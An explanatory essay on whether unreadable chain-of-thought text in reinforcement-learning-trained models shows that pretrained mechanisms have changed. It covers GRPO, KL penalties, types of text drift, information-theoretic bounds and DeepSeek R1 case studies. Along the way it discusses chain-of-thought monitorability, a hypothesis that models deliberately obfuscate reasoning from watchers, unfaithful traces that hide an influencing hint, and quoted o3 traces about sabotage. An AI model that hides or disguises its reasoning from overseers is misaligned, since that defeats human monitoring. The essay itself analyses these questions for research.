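# Unreadable reasoning text as evidence that reinforcement learning has changed a model's pretrained mechanisms

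## How reasoning models are trained and the ways their text can change

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, they fit a network to a very large body of human text. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The written reasoning starts out in ordinary human language, but after a long course of reinforcement learning it sometimes switches between languages, becomes ungrammatical, repeats an odd word, or uses a familiar word for something unfamiliar.

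Unreadable reasoning text might be an early, easily observed sign that reinforcement learning has changed how the network computes its answers. It might also be only a change in writing style, with the pretrained mechanisms mostly intact. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### Pretraining and the reasoning trace

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities using billions of numbers called weights. Pretraining adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in the training text. The model after pretraining, before any fine-tuning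 or reinforcement learning, is called the base model.

Written working helps a model because only so much reasoning fits into a single run. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this to multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in one's head. The first partial product, 17,468, is easy to get but hard to remember while computing the next, unless it is written down. A model's own output, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, works as scratch paper in the same way. A base model's traces look like human working because pretraining fitted the model to human writing. But a trace doesn't have to be readable to people for the answer to come out right. It only has to be useful to the model on its next run.

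### Rewarding the answer and ignoring the working

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct final result and does not grade the reasoning that led to it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a version in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Training pushes up the average score.

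A common way to do the pushing is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

1. Take a question and sample a group of complete outputs from the current model, each with its own trace and answer.
2. Check the answers and give each output a reward.
3. Compute each output's advantage: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
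4. Assign that advantage to every token in the output, and change the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable where they stood and tokens with a negative one less probable.

Suppose a group of sixteen outputs contains four right answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token in a right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in a wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the question provides no training signal. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with questions that have both right and wrong answers.

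*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model for 10,400 steps. Each step used sixteen outputs for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million traces. The reward covered correctness and a simple format, but not wording.

Step 4 makes everything in a trace slightly more probable if the answer is right, whether it is a clever substitution, a false start or the word "marinade". A word that doesn't affect the outcome gets pushed up in some samples and down in others. With unlimited samples these pushes would cancel, but with sixteen they cancel only roughly, so the word can become more probable by chance. *DeepSeekMath* also explores process supervision, in which a second model scores each reasoning step. DeepSeek-AI decided against neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training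 exploit their errors.

GRPO limits how far a single update can raise a token's probability by clipping the ratio of new to old probability, by default at about 1.2 on the upper side. *DAPO* points out that this ceiling restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. *DAPO* therefore raises the limit to 1.28, and *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's account of its first reasoning model, gives a range of 1.26 to 1.28. Both teams wanted more exploration of unlikely reasoning steps, but the higher limit presumably also lets the probability of unlikely wording rise faster.

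### The KL penalty, and why developers drop it

An older safeguard penalizes the trained model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and a frozen reference model. KL divergence, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a text to the reference model's, averaged over text from the trained model. A token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 contributes the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats, each time it appears. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.18. With β at 0.001, the value for R1-Zero, it is about 0.005, which is very small compared with a reward of 1.

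The penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a learned model produces the reward. A policy trained only to maximize that reward may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A rule that compares one number with another leaves much less to exploit, so there is less reason for the penalty. *DAPO* drops it because a model trained for long reasoning can move far from its initial distribution anyway. The Mistral team made the same observation and added that keeping a copy of the reference model takes computing power. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics. *LANG* (2026), a paper on multilingual reasoning, sets β to zero "following the common practice".

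In models that handle images as well as text, *APO* (2025) found problems with training without the penalty. The model trained without it learned faster at first but then got worse, while the model trained with it kept improving and did better on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the decline to the model forgetting earlier knowledge.

Even when a training recipe includes the penalty, it may not keep the model close to the base model. DeepSeek-AI replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty measured distance from a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) rather than from the base model, so slow drift would incur little penalty.

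### Legibility is not faithfulness

Legibility is how well a human or another model can read and follow a reasoning trace. Faithfulness is how closely the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about strange text depends on distinguishing them.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) contains grading instructions that show one side of the gap. Legibility there asks whether an unaided person can follow the trace, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. A separate score, coverage, asks whether the trace contains all the reasoning the answer needed. A trace in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and still get full marks for coverage. (Coverage is not faithfulness either: a complete argument on the page need not be the one the network used.)

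A readable trace can also be an inaccurate account of why a model gave its answer. One standard test adds a remark to a question, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model becomes more likely to answer B, and its trace justifies the answer fluently without mentioning the professor.

Researchers can also find evidence inside a network without finding it in the text, or the reverse. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran two case studies across three open-weight reasoning models. In the study of security vulnerabilities, probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal activity) and experiments that disabled parts of that activity gave evidence of an internal representation with causal influence. Yet a monitor with access to the reference answer did no better than always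 guessing the more common label. In the study of hints from an authority, a monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism.

### Five kinds of text drift

Text drift means any lasting change in the wording of reasoning traces over training, measured against the base model or an earlier checkpoint. Traces can drift and stay readable, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to write "wait" much more often at one point in training. Five kinds of drift make traces harder to read.

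Language mixing is the use of words from a language other than the prompt's. For example, an English trace might contain "so x is 至少 7", where 至少 means "at least". In preliminary experiments, the Mistral team frequently saw English, Chinese and Russian words mixed in otherwise coherent outputs. A small extra reward for keeping the problem, trace and answer in one language nearly stopped this.

Compression reduces a reasoning trace to telegraphic phrases. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), quotes OpenAI's model o3 on how to "sabotage in more direct way", which omits the word "a" but keeps its meaning.

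Filler words repeat with no evident meaning. Another o3 trace in the same post contains the string "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

In meaning shift, an ordinary word comes to stand for something else. In o3's traces, "watchers" seems to refer to people who may be reading the trace, and *On Thinkish* lists "fudge" as a word for sabotage. This kind of change is the hardest to establish. Vocabulary and grammar stay normal, so a count of foreign or rare words can miss it. The apparent new meaning can also fit the ordinary one, since people who may be reading the trace are "watchers" in plain English too.

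Random-token text looks like tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, includes a trace about saving up for a phone, with "DataURL", "MethodInfo" and "ColumnStyles" scattered through it. The trace still contains all the arithmetic: $800 minus $240 is $560, which takes seven weeks to save at $80 a week.

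### Six explanations for strange text

In a post, 1a3orn lists six possible causes for why training would change reasoning text in these ways, and tries to say what we would expect to see if each were at work. Several of these causes can operate together.

The most discussed explanation for unreadable reasoning text is that the model has developed a new and better language, using words in nonstandard ways because that helps it get answers. If so, removing the odd words should hurt performance badly, and their frequencies should follow the pattern of human languages, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Meaning shift, compression and coherent language mixing fit this explanation, but runs of the word "illusions" do not seem to.

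Filler words and random-token text fit better with what the post calls spandrels, after the evolutionary term for by-products with no function of their own. A model happens to repeat a word in some successful traces, and the training step that rewards the good reasoning also rewards the repetition. Deleting such text should have little or no effect on the model's performance.

Under the context refresh hypothesis, filler is useful even though it has no meaning. Recent text strongly influences what a model writes next, so a long stretch of nonsense could move a failed approach further back in the context and make a new one more likely. The post quotes an o3 trace in which the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it should step back, and then returns to the task. If the hypothesis is right, filler should come in large blocks, removing it should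 hurt performance somewhat, and models with tools should produce less of it, since a tool call also interrupts a failed approach.

Deliberate obfuscation, in which the model hides its reasoning from human readers, would fit meaning shift best. 1a3orn does not find it credible and thinks it could arise only if developers train on the content of the traces. If models were obfuscating, strange words should be more common in alignment tests, where a reader is likely to be checking. But o3 used at least one such word, "marinade", less often on alignment puzzles (6,943 times its frequency in normal human text) than on science puzzles (8,344 times).

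Natural drift can occur without any benefit, because nothing holds the wording in place. It could produce language mixing, meaning shift and dropped grammar. A commenter under the post objected that GRPO's KL penalty keeps outputs close to the original model, but this objection doesn't apply to the many recipes without one. If drift is the cause, enforcing normal language should not reduce performance. The evidence on this is split. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a slight loss of performance from a reward for language consistency, while *Magistral* reports that its version maintained performance.

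The last cause is conflicting shards, two learned routines that work well separately but produce nonsense when a question triggers both. This could explain bursts of filler or a sudden change of language on unusual questions. It does not predict a large rise in strange text during training.

Jozdien, a researcher who commented on the post, noted that a trace without its usual words is unfamiliar input to the model, so removing them may lower accuracy even if they carried no reasoning. This complicates the predictions about removal, which otherwise look the easiest to test. 1a3orn also expects the causes to follow one another. A word could begin as a spandrel, persist because it refreshes the context, and eventually contribute to the reasoning.

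### Three levels of departure from the base model

The six explanations differ on what has happened inside the network. To compare them, we need to distinguish three senses in which a trained model can differ from its base model.

A trained model can differ from its base model in its output distribution, the probabilities it gives to possible texts. Text drift is one such change, and KL divergence measures the size of the change. The change can affect very few generation steps. *FIPO* (2026), citing its team's earlier work, reports that the output distribution was identical before and after reinforcement learning in over 98% of steps. Training can also make some texts more likely without adding new ones. In open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' traces already lay within the range of what the base model would generate, and that the base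 model solved more problems than the trained one when given enough attempts at each.

After reinforcement learning, a model can differ from its pretrained version in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Any change in the output probabilities for a given input requires some change in the weights. The size of the weight change alone is a poor guide to how much the output changes, because the output can be transformed by small changes to some weights and unaffected by large changes to others.

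A reasoning model can also differ from its base model in its mechanisms, which are the internal features, directions and circuits it uses to compute an output. A feature is something the network represents, such as the fact that the current text is in Chinese. A direction is the pattern of internal activity that encodes a feature, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a step of the computation. A model's mechanisms have changed if one from pretraining has disappeared, does a different job, or has been replaced by a new one. A base model trained on Chinese and English already has the mechanisms to write both, so a trace that switches to Chinese may show only that later training has made the switch more likely.

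Researchers use findings about pretrained models to predict later ones, and the findings carry over only if the mechanisms persist, so they want to know whether changes in a model's outputs can be an early sign that its mechanisms have changed. The sign has to be early to be useful, because with enough time and effort they can examine the mechanisms directly. Suppose someone finds a direction in a base model that encodes whether a statement is true, and builds a probe on it to check later versions. The probe still works if reinforcement learning has left the direction alone, but if training has moved it, the probe keeps returning numbers that no longer measure truth, and the failure isn't visible in its output. Repeating the whole analysis at every checkpoint would catch the failure but take a lot of work, while reading the reasoning traces takes almost none.

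## What a change in the text can and cannot prove in theory

Part of the inference from text to mechanism is arithmetic and needs no experiment. Odd text proves something about a model's outputs, though less than one might hope. By itself, it proves very little about how the network computes them.

### A lower bound on how far the outputs have moved

Suppose a base model mixes languages in 1% of its reasoning traces, and in 20% after reinforcement learning, on the same questions and with the same sampling settings. The two versions must give different probabilities to some traces. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower bound on how much they differ. For any statistic of a trace, such as whether it mixes languages or how often it contains the word "illusions", the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over traces is at least as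 large as the KL divergence between their distributions of that statistic.

The reason is that the total splits into two parts:

KL(traces) = KL(statistic) + average KL(traces with the same value of the statistic)

The last term can't be negative. For a yes-or-no statistic that is true of a share a of the trained model's traces and a share b of the base model's, the first term is

a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

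With a = 0.20 and b = 0.01 this gives 0.60 − 0.17, so the models are at least 0.43 nats per trace apart. Someone who knows both rates could use language mixing alone to guess which model wrote a batch of traces. If the trained model wrote them, the expected evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about seven traces, since log 20 is 3.0 and 3.0/0.43 is about 7.

Readable text sets no upper limit on the divergence, because the second term can be any size. If a trained model answers a certain question with the same flawless English proof every time, and the base model would write that exact proof with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the divergence is about 230 nats. A drop in language mixing from 1% to zero accounts for only 0.01 of those nats. A check for legibility would miss the change, but another statistic, such as the number of different proofs in a hundred samples, would reveal it.

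Even a positive result shows little, because nobody doubts that training moves the output distribution. The interesting question is how far it moves. A difference of 0.43 nats over a trace of 4,000 tokens averages about 0.0001 nats per token, and all of it could come from one decision per trace about whether to switch languages.

### How much drift a higher score requires

A model's output distribution must change somewhat for it to get more answers right. The same inequality, with correctness as the statistic, gives the minimum change. If the base model succeeds on a question with probability p and the trained model always succeeds, the divergence is at least log(1/p).

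Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that one distribution sits exactly at this minimum. To produce it, sample from the base model, throw away every trace with a wrong answer, and keep the rest in their original proportions. For any other distribution q that contains only correct traces,

KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ base restricted to correct traces) + log(1/p)

With p = 1/64, the minimum is 4.2 nats, or about 0.001 nats per token over 4,000 tokens. If the trained model succeeds 80% of the time, the minimum is 2.8 nats.

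At each point in a trace, this nearest solution, the restricted distribution, multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the ratio of the chance of success after that token to the chance before it. Suppose the base model is equally likely to try two methods, one of which leads to the right answer nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. The chance of success before the choice is 0.5, so the probability of the better method rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9. A word that never affects the chance of success has a ratio of 1, so its probability does not change.

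Filler words should therefore stay rare in the nearest solution, but language mixing might not. If mixed traces are right more often than others, their share rises, up to a limit of the base rate divided by p. For a base rate of 1% and p = 1/64, that limit is 64%. So a short distance in nats still allows a visible change in wording if that wording correlates with success.

In theory, a KL penalty gives almost the same result. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a paper on forgetting, gives the best possible distribution under such a penalty, which is the base probability of each trace multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. If correct traces earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.04, the odds of a correct trace over a wrong one rise by a factor of e²⁵, about 72 billion. Nearly all the probability then falls on correct traces, in the same proportions to each other as in the base model.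 Without the penalty, every distribution over correct traces earns the same reward, including one in which each trace ends with a page of "illusions". The reward then doesn't determine the wording, which depends on the path that training takes.

As p nears zero, the distance grows slowly, reaching only 13.8 nats at one success in a million. (At p = 0 it is infinite, and the proof assumes that p is positive.) The training signal disappears much sooner. A group of sixteen outputs has a 22% chance of containing a right answer when p is 1/64, but only one chance in 62,500 when p is one in a million, and GRPO gets no signal from a group that is all wrong. Training then has to raise p indirectly, for instance through practice on easier questions, and the formula does not limit how the wording might change along the way.

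Average success rates can hide questions that the base model almost never solves. If the base model solves half the questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability one in a million, its average success rate is 45%, which would suggest a distance of 0.8 nats. The true average distance is 7.0 nats. How often such questions come up has to be measured, and Yue and colleagues' results with many attempts per problem suggest that they are not typical of what current open models learn to solve.

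The existence of a near solution also doesn't mean that training finds it. A theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues gives some reason to think it does. They treat each update as restricting the current model to its correct traces and then fitting the network to the result. Under demanding conditions, repeating this leads to the always-correct distribution closest to the starting point, even without a KL penalty. The distributions that the network can represent must form an exponential family, one of them must be always correct, and the fitting errors must have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not in general meet the first condition. In their small image-classification test, a network trained directly on the closest distribution kept more of an earlier skill than one trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning probably reached a solution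 near the closest one rather than the closest one itself.

To follow the restricted distribution, a network has to recognize, partway through a trace, which next step makes success more likely. That may take a good deal of new computation, so a network whose output distribution is within a few nats of the pretrained model's may still use different mechanisms.

### How useless words can spread

Because GRPO credits or blames a whole trace at once, a word can spread without helping. Take a group of sixteen outputs with four right answers, and a meaningless word that appears in two of the sixteen at random. Adding up the advantages of the two outputs gives:

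| Outputs that contain the word | Chance | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5% | +3.46 |
| One right, one wrong | 40% | +1.15 |
| Both wrong | 55% | −1.15 |

The average push is exactly zero, but the word gets pushed up in 45% of such groups and down in the rest. With no KL penalty, nothing pulls the word back towards its original frequency after a chance run of upward pushes. Once it is more common, it appears in more outputs, so later updates act on it more often. If the word correlates with reward without causing it, for example because the model tends to write it just after finding the right method, training would make it steadily more common.

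Caleb Biddulph had expected reinforcement learning to make reasoning traces efficient, with every token directly useful, but came to think that they contain many useless tokens. Biddulph's essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares this to the vestigial organs that evolution leaves behind. It describes vestigial reasoning as text that training once reinforced but that does nothing for the trained model. Such text may have helped earlier in training, or it may only have appeared in successful attempts without contributing to them.

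In the main example, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or reject loan applications. A hidden rule, such as "approve Canadians", determines the reward. Early on, the model sometimes approves a Canadian for irrelevant reasons, and the update strengthens both the approval and those reasons. Later, the model learns to get from nationality to the answer within a single run of the network. After that, a reasoning trace that mentions nationality earns no more reward than one that doesn't, and the irrelevant reasons remain.

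At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the trained model answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. Its agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That is possible, but the drop is sizable. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would score 50%, so even with the better prompt the model lost more than a third of its margin over guessing.

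Another result from the loan experiments is stronger evidence for the role of correlation. Arditi's team varied the hidden rule and checked how often the model mentioned the attribute that mattered. The model tended to mention the attribute more after training if using it had correlated with right answers beforehand, and less if using it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, under the rule "approve if net income is negative", a base model that brings up income will usually count a high income in the applicant's favor and get the answer wrong, so training favors traces that put less emphasis on income.

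All of these traces are still in fluent English about creditworthiness, even though the network has acquired a new internal rule. The example explains strange text, but it is equally a reason not to treat legible text as evidence that a network's mechanisms are unchanged.

Biddulph extends the idea to strange text in a comment on the post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*. There, Biddulph compares o3's repeated "disclaim" to drift in a human language and notes that repeating a word several times in a row is hardly efficient. Dropped grammar fits the idea less well, because shorter text has no advantage if useless tokens are not penalized. The guess in Biddulph's essay is that overlong traces sometimes run out of room and fail, so training favors leaving out small words.

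A commenter under the essay objected that vestigial text should mostly disappear if developers penalize length and reward only the outcome. Biddulph largely agreed. GRPO's use of the standard deviation supports the objection, because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. In a group where all sixteen answers are right, even a tiny length penalty produces advantages of ordinary size that all favor shorter traces. Filler that survived long training of this kind would be harder to dismiss as useless.

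Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, uses the term more loosely, calling tokens "vestigially useful" if they contain no reasoning themselves but help it along, perhaps by giving the network more forward passes in which to reason. Jose proposes this because a model in one experiment did worse when it had to answer from only the legible part of its trace. Earlier work found that training on only the least predictable fifth of tokens can improve results, and that the most important tokens connect one line of reasoning to the next. Jose suggests that heavy training might concentrate on these connecting tokens and neglect the wording around them, which could explain why useful tokens end up in unreadable text.

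Biddulph replied that "vestigial" was supposed to mean useless, but allowed that a model could come to expect meaningless words and become confused without them. If the words are useless, the network could be computing its answers as it would without them, but if they help, some part of the computation now depends on them. Biddulph proposed deleting the illegible tokens from a model's own traces, or replacing them with dots, and then fine-tuning the model on the edited traces with the original answers. If the model recovers its accuracy after deletion, it did not need the words, and if it recovers only with dots, it needed the extra forward passes but not the words themselves.

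### One added direction can switch the language

Large changes in text can come from small changes inside a network. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's output, compares methods that need no retraining. The most successful method is also one of the simplest. To steer a model toward Russian, for example, it averages the network's internal activity at one layer across ten million tokens of Russian, does the same for English, and subtracts the English average from the Russian one. It then adds a multiple of the difference to the activity at that layer while the model writes, leaving all the weights unchanged.

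In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method averaged 84.5 out of 100 across 32 target languages, compared with 67.7 for an instruction in the prompt. The score combines the share of answers in the right language with another model's rating of their relevance. Chinese scored 97.6 and Tibetan 8.5. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature produced the target language in up to 90% of outputs. Steering can also reduce language mixing. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025), a single projection along a language direction cut an index of mixing by 63 to 99%, although strong settings could make the text repetitive or degenerate.

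If a base model answers an English question in Chinese once in ten thousand times, and a steered version always does, the data-processing inequality puts their output distributions at least 9.2 nats apart. That is more than twice the minimum distance for learning to solve a problem with a base success rate of 1/64. But the language switch needs only one added vector, while learning to solve the problem may need new computation. Ranking the two changes by output distance could therefore give the wrong answer about which one changed the model's mechanisms more.

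Steering vectors can also change how a model reasons. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that, in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, adding certain vectors to their activations increased backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, and subtracting them reduced both.

Steering shows only that a small internal change is enough to produce a mixture of languages. Reinforcement learning might produce the same mixture through a much larger change. *CLaS-Bench* also tested answers to open-ended questions, where a relevance rating is weak evidence of whether a model could still carry out a long calculation after the switch. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a usable language direction in both Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, but its geometry differed between the two models. It also reports resistance around layer 12 when steering from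 English to Chinese, but none from Chinese to English.

### Different circuits can write the same text

In the reverse case, the mechanism changes but the text does not. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain. At the time of the response, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input. The paper measures evidence by D, the KL divergence per trial between the network under study and the nearest one for which a claim about its mechanism would be false. To establish the claim with an error rate of at most α, an experimenter needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. If the experimenter observes only inputs and outputs, D is zero in this example, so no number of trials is enough. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1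 in about 17 trials.

Trained networks differ in less contrived ways. He and colleagues examined thirty small recurrent networks that had learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. To find the units that carried this information, they replaced the activity of a few units with activity from a different input and checked whether the output followed the replacement. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

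The same method gave a similar result in language models on a task of choosing which of two names comes next. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights needed only two, and all six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. In one model, with a stricter threshold, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. This change may be less significant than it looks, since a slight change in one head's contribution can determine whether a set of heads meets the threshold.

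*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the vectors from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. It was already known that if two models give identical probabilities for every input and their vectors span the whole space, one model's vectors are a linear transformation of the other's. The paper proves that if the probabilities are only nearly identical, there may be no linear transformation that relates the vectors, however small the KL divergence between the models.

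The construction uses models that put almost all their probability on the same top token. They can arrange the remaining tokens quite differently, but this barely changes the KL divergence because those tokens have so little probability. Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance based on log-probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more weight, and show that closeness by that measure does imply similar vectors. But estimating this distance requires the full list of probabilities, and someone who reads traces sees only the tokens the model picked.

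Unchanged text can't rule out a hidden change of circuit, but none of this makes such a change likely in practice. Most of these comparisons involve networks trained separately, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the base model's own weights, and there is no obvious reason why it would rebuild a circuit that already works.

Looking inside the network doesn't automatically settle the question either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Within a single network, they found several circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly and several algorithms that matched its internal states equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing only how common the input words are leads circuit-finding methods to structurally different circuits that carry out the same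 computation. A difference between the circuits found before and after reinforcement learning is therefore evidence of a changed mechanism only if it is larger than the difference between circuits found in two searches of the base model.

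## What released models write

Most of what people know about strange reasoning text comes from reading the output of finished models. This takes little effort, but the output reflects everything the developer did during training, as well as the software and settings of whoever runs the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good first example because its training history is simple. DeepSeek-AI trained it directly from a base model, published the method, and gave no reward for wording.

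### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language-consistency reward

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's traces were hard to read and that some combined English and Chinese. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-AI suggests that the languages mixed because the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. If so, reinforcement learning only had to weaken the model's tendency to keep the two languages apart.

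R1-Zero's text also changed in a readable way. Three people chose ten words typical of reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and DeepSeek-AI counted them during training. The count rose five- to sevenfold from start to end. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

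That may be right, but the outputs also grew much longer during training, so a count of words like "wait" would rise even if their share of the text stayed the same. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped. Someone who tracked only the word "wait" would have seen a sudden change at about this time and could not have told whether a new method of reasoning or the higher length limit caused it.

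To reduce language mixing in R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward, which is the fraction of words in the trace that are in the target language. A 400-word trace for an English question scores 0.95 if 20 of its words are Chinese. Training adds this score to the reward for a correct answer.

In a group with both right and wrong answers, correctness affects the reward most, because a wrong answer loses a full point and the 20 stray words reduce the reward by only 0.05. But when every answer in the group is right, the rewards differ only by small amounts for language consistency. GRPO scales up these differences just as it would a small length penalty, so training favors the traces with more consistent language.

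*DeepSeek-R1* reports a "slight degradation" in performance from the language consistency reward. The test behind this claim, described in the supplement, was quite narrow. DeepSeek-AI tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion parameters compared with R1's 671 billion. The small model's language consistency slowly fell over about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning without the reward, but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME problems was about the same in both runs, and accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the reward.

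Discouraging Chinese words apparently didn't hurt the small model's mathematics, which is some evidence that it didn't need them for any step. The coding result may mean that mixing helped slightly, but the loss could also come from training on two goals at once. Even without the reward, the drift was modest. DeepSeek-AI plots the consistency score on a scale from 0.86 to 1.00, so most words stayed in the target language throughout.

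### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

R1 is not a continuation of R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on edited reasoning traces before starting reinforcement learning again. The team made these traces roughly as follows:

1. Collect thousands of reasoning prompts and sample several traces for each from R1-Zero.
2. Keep the traces that reach the right answer in a readable format, using rules to filter out repetition and language mixing.
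3. Have people rewrite traces in a conversational style, then give these to a language model as examples so that it can rewrite more.
4. Have people check the results.

The team also told DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose assistant, to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

After a first round of reinforcement learning with the language-consistency reward, DeepSeek-AI sampled about 600,000 more reasoning examples for another round of fine-tuning. The model's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so the team discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model for harmlessness scored the entire output, including the reasoning.

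The editing changed the style of the traces in ways unrelated to solving problems. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek-AI chose this style because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. In the supplement, DeepSeek-AI warns that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects the company's engineering and doesn't show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence.

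According to a Nature Asia press summary (2025), R1 scored 79.8% and R1-Zero 77.9% on the same mathematics benchmark, and R1 still sometimes mixes languages. The two models share a base model and have similar accuracy in mathematics, but they write noticeably different text. Much of the difference comes from people rewriting examples and filtering out unreadable ones, so R1's cleaner traces are not evidence that reinforcement learning changed its mechanisms less than R1-Zero's.

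### Jose's study of fourteen models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose tried to measure how common unreadable reasoning is by giving 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry. The ten reasoning models were R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four, which Jose classed as non-reasoning models, were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, and two smaller models that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on R1's outputs.

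OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the reasoning for illegibility, giving clear text a 1 and less legible text higher scores. One question was how many organic products can form when a labeled version of bromobenzene reacts with sodium amide. R1's trace starts with ordinary sentences that score 1. A later passage, which scores 5, has a composer's name in the middle of a chemical term: "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". By the end, the trace reads "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which scores 8. Jose considers text above 5 fairly difficult to monitor.

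Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, but always returned to legible text for the answer. Traces usually started out legible and became less so, and they were less legible on harder questions. Model size made little difference. The average scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the two models fine-tuned on R1's outputs.

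Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. Jose calls V3 the base model of R1 and R1-Zero, but DeepSeek uses that term for V3-Base, which it fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning to produce V3. The models Jose compared were therefore all trained from V3-Base, and DeepSeek had already trained V3 to write good answers for users. Isolating what reinforcement learning did to R1-Zero's text would require comparing it with V3-Base's text on the same questions.

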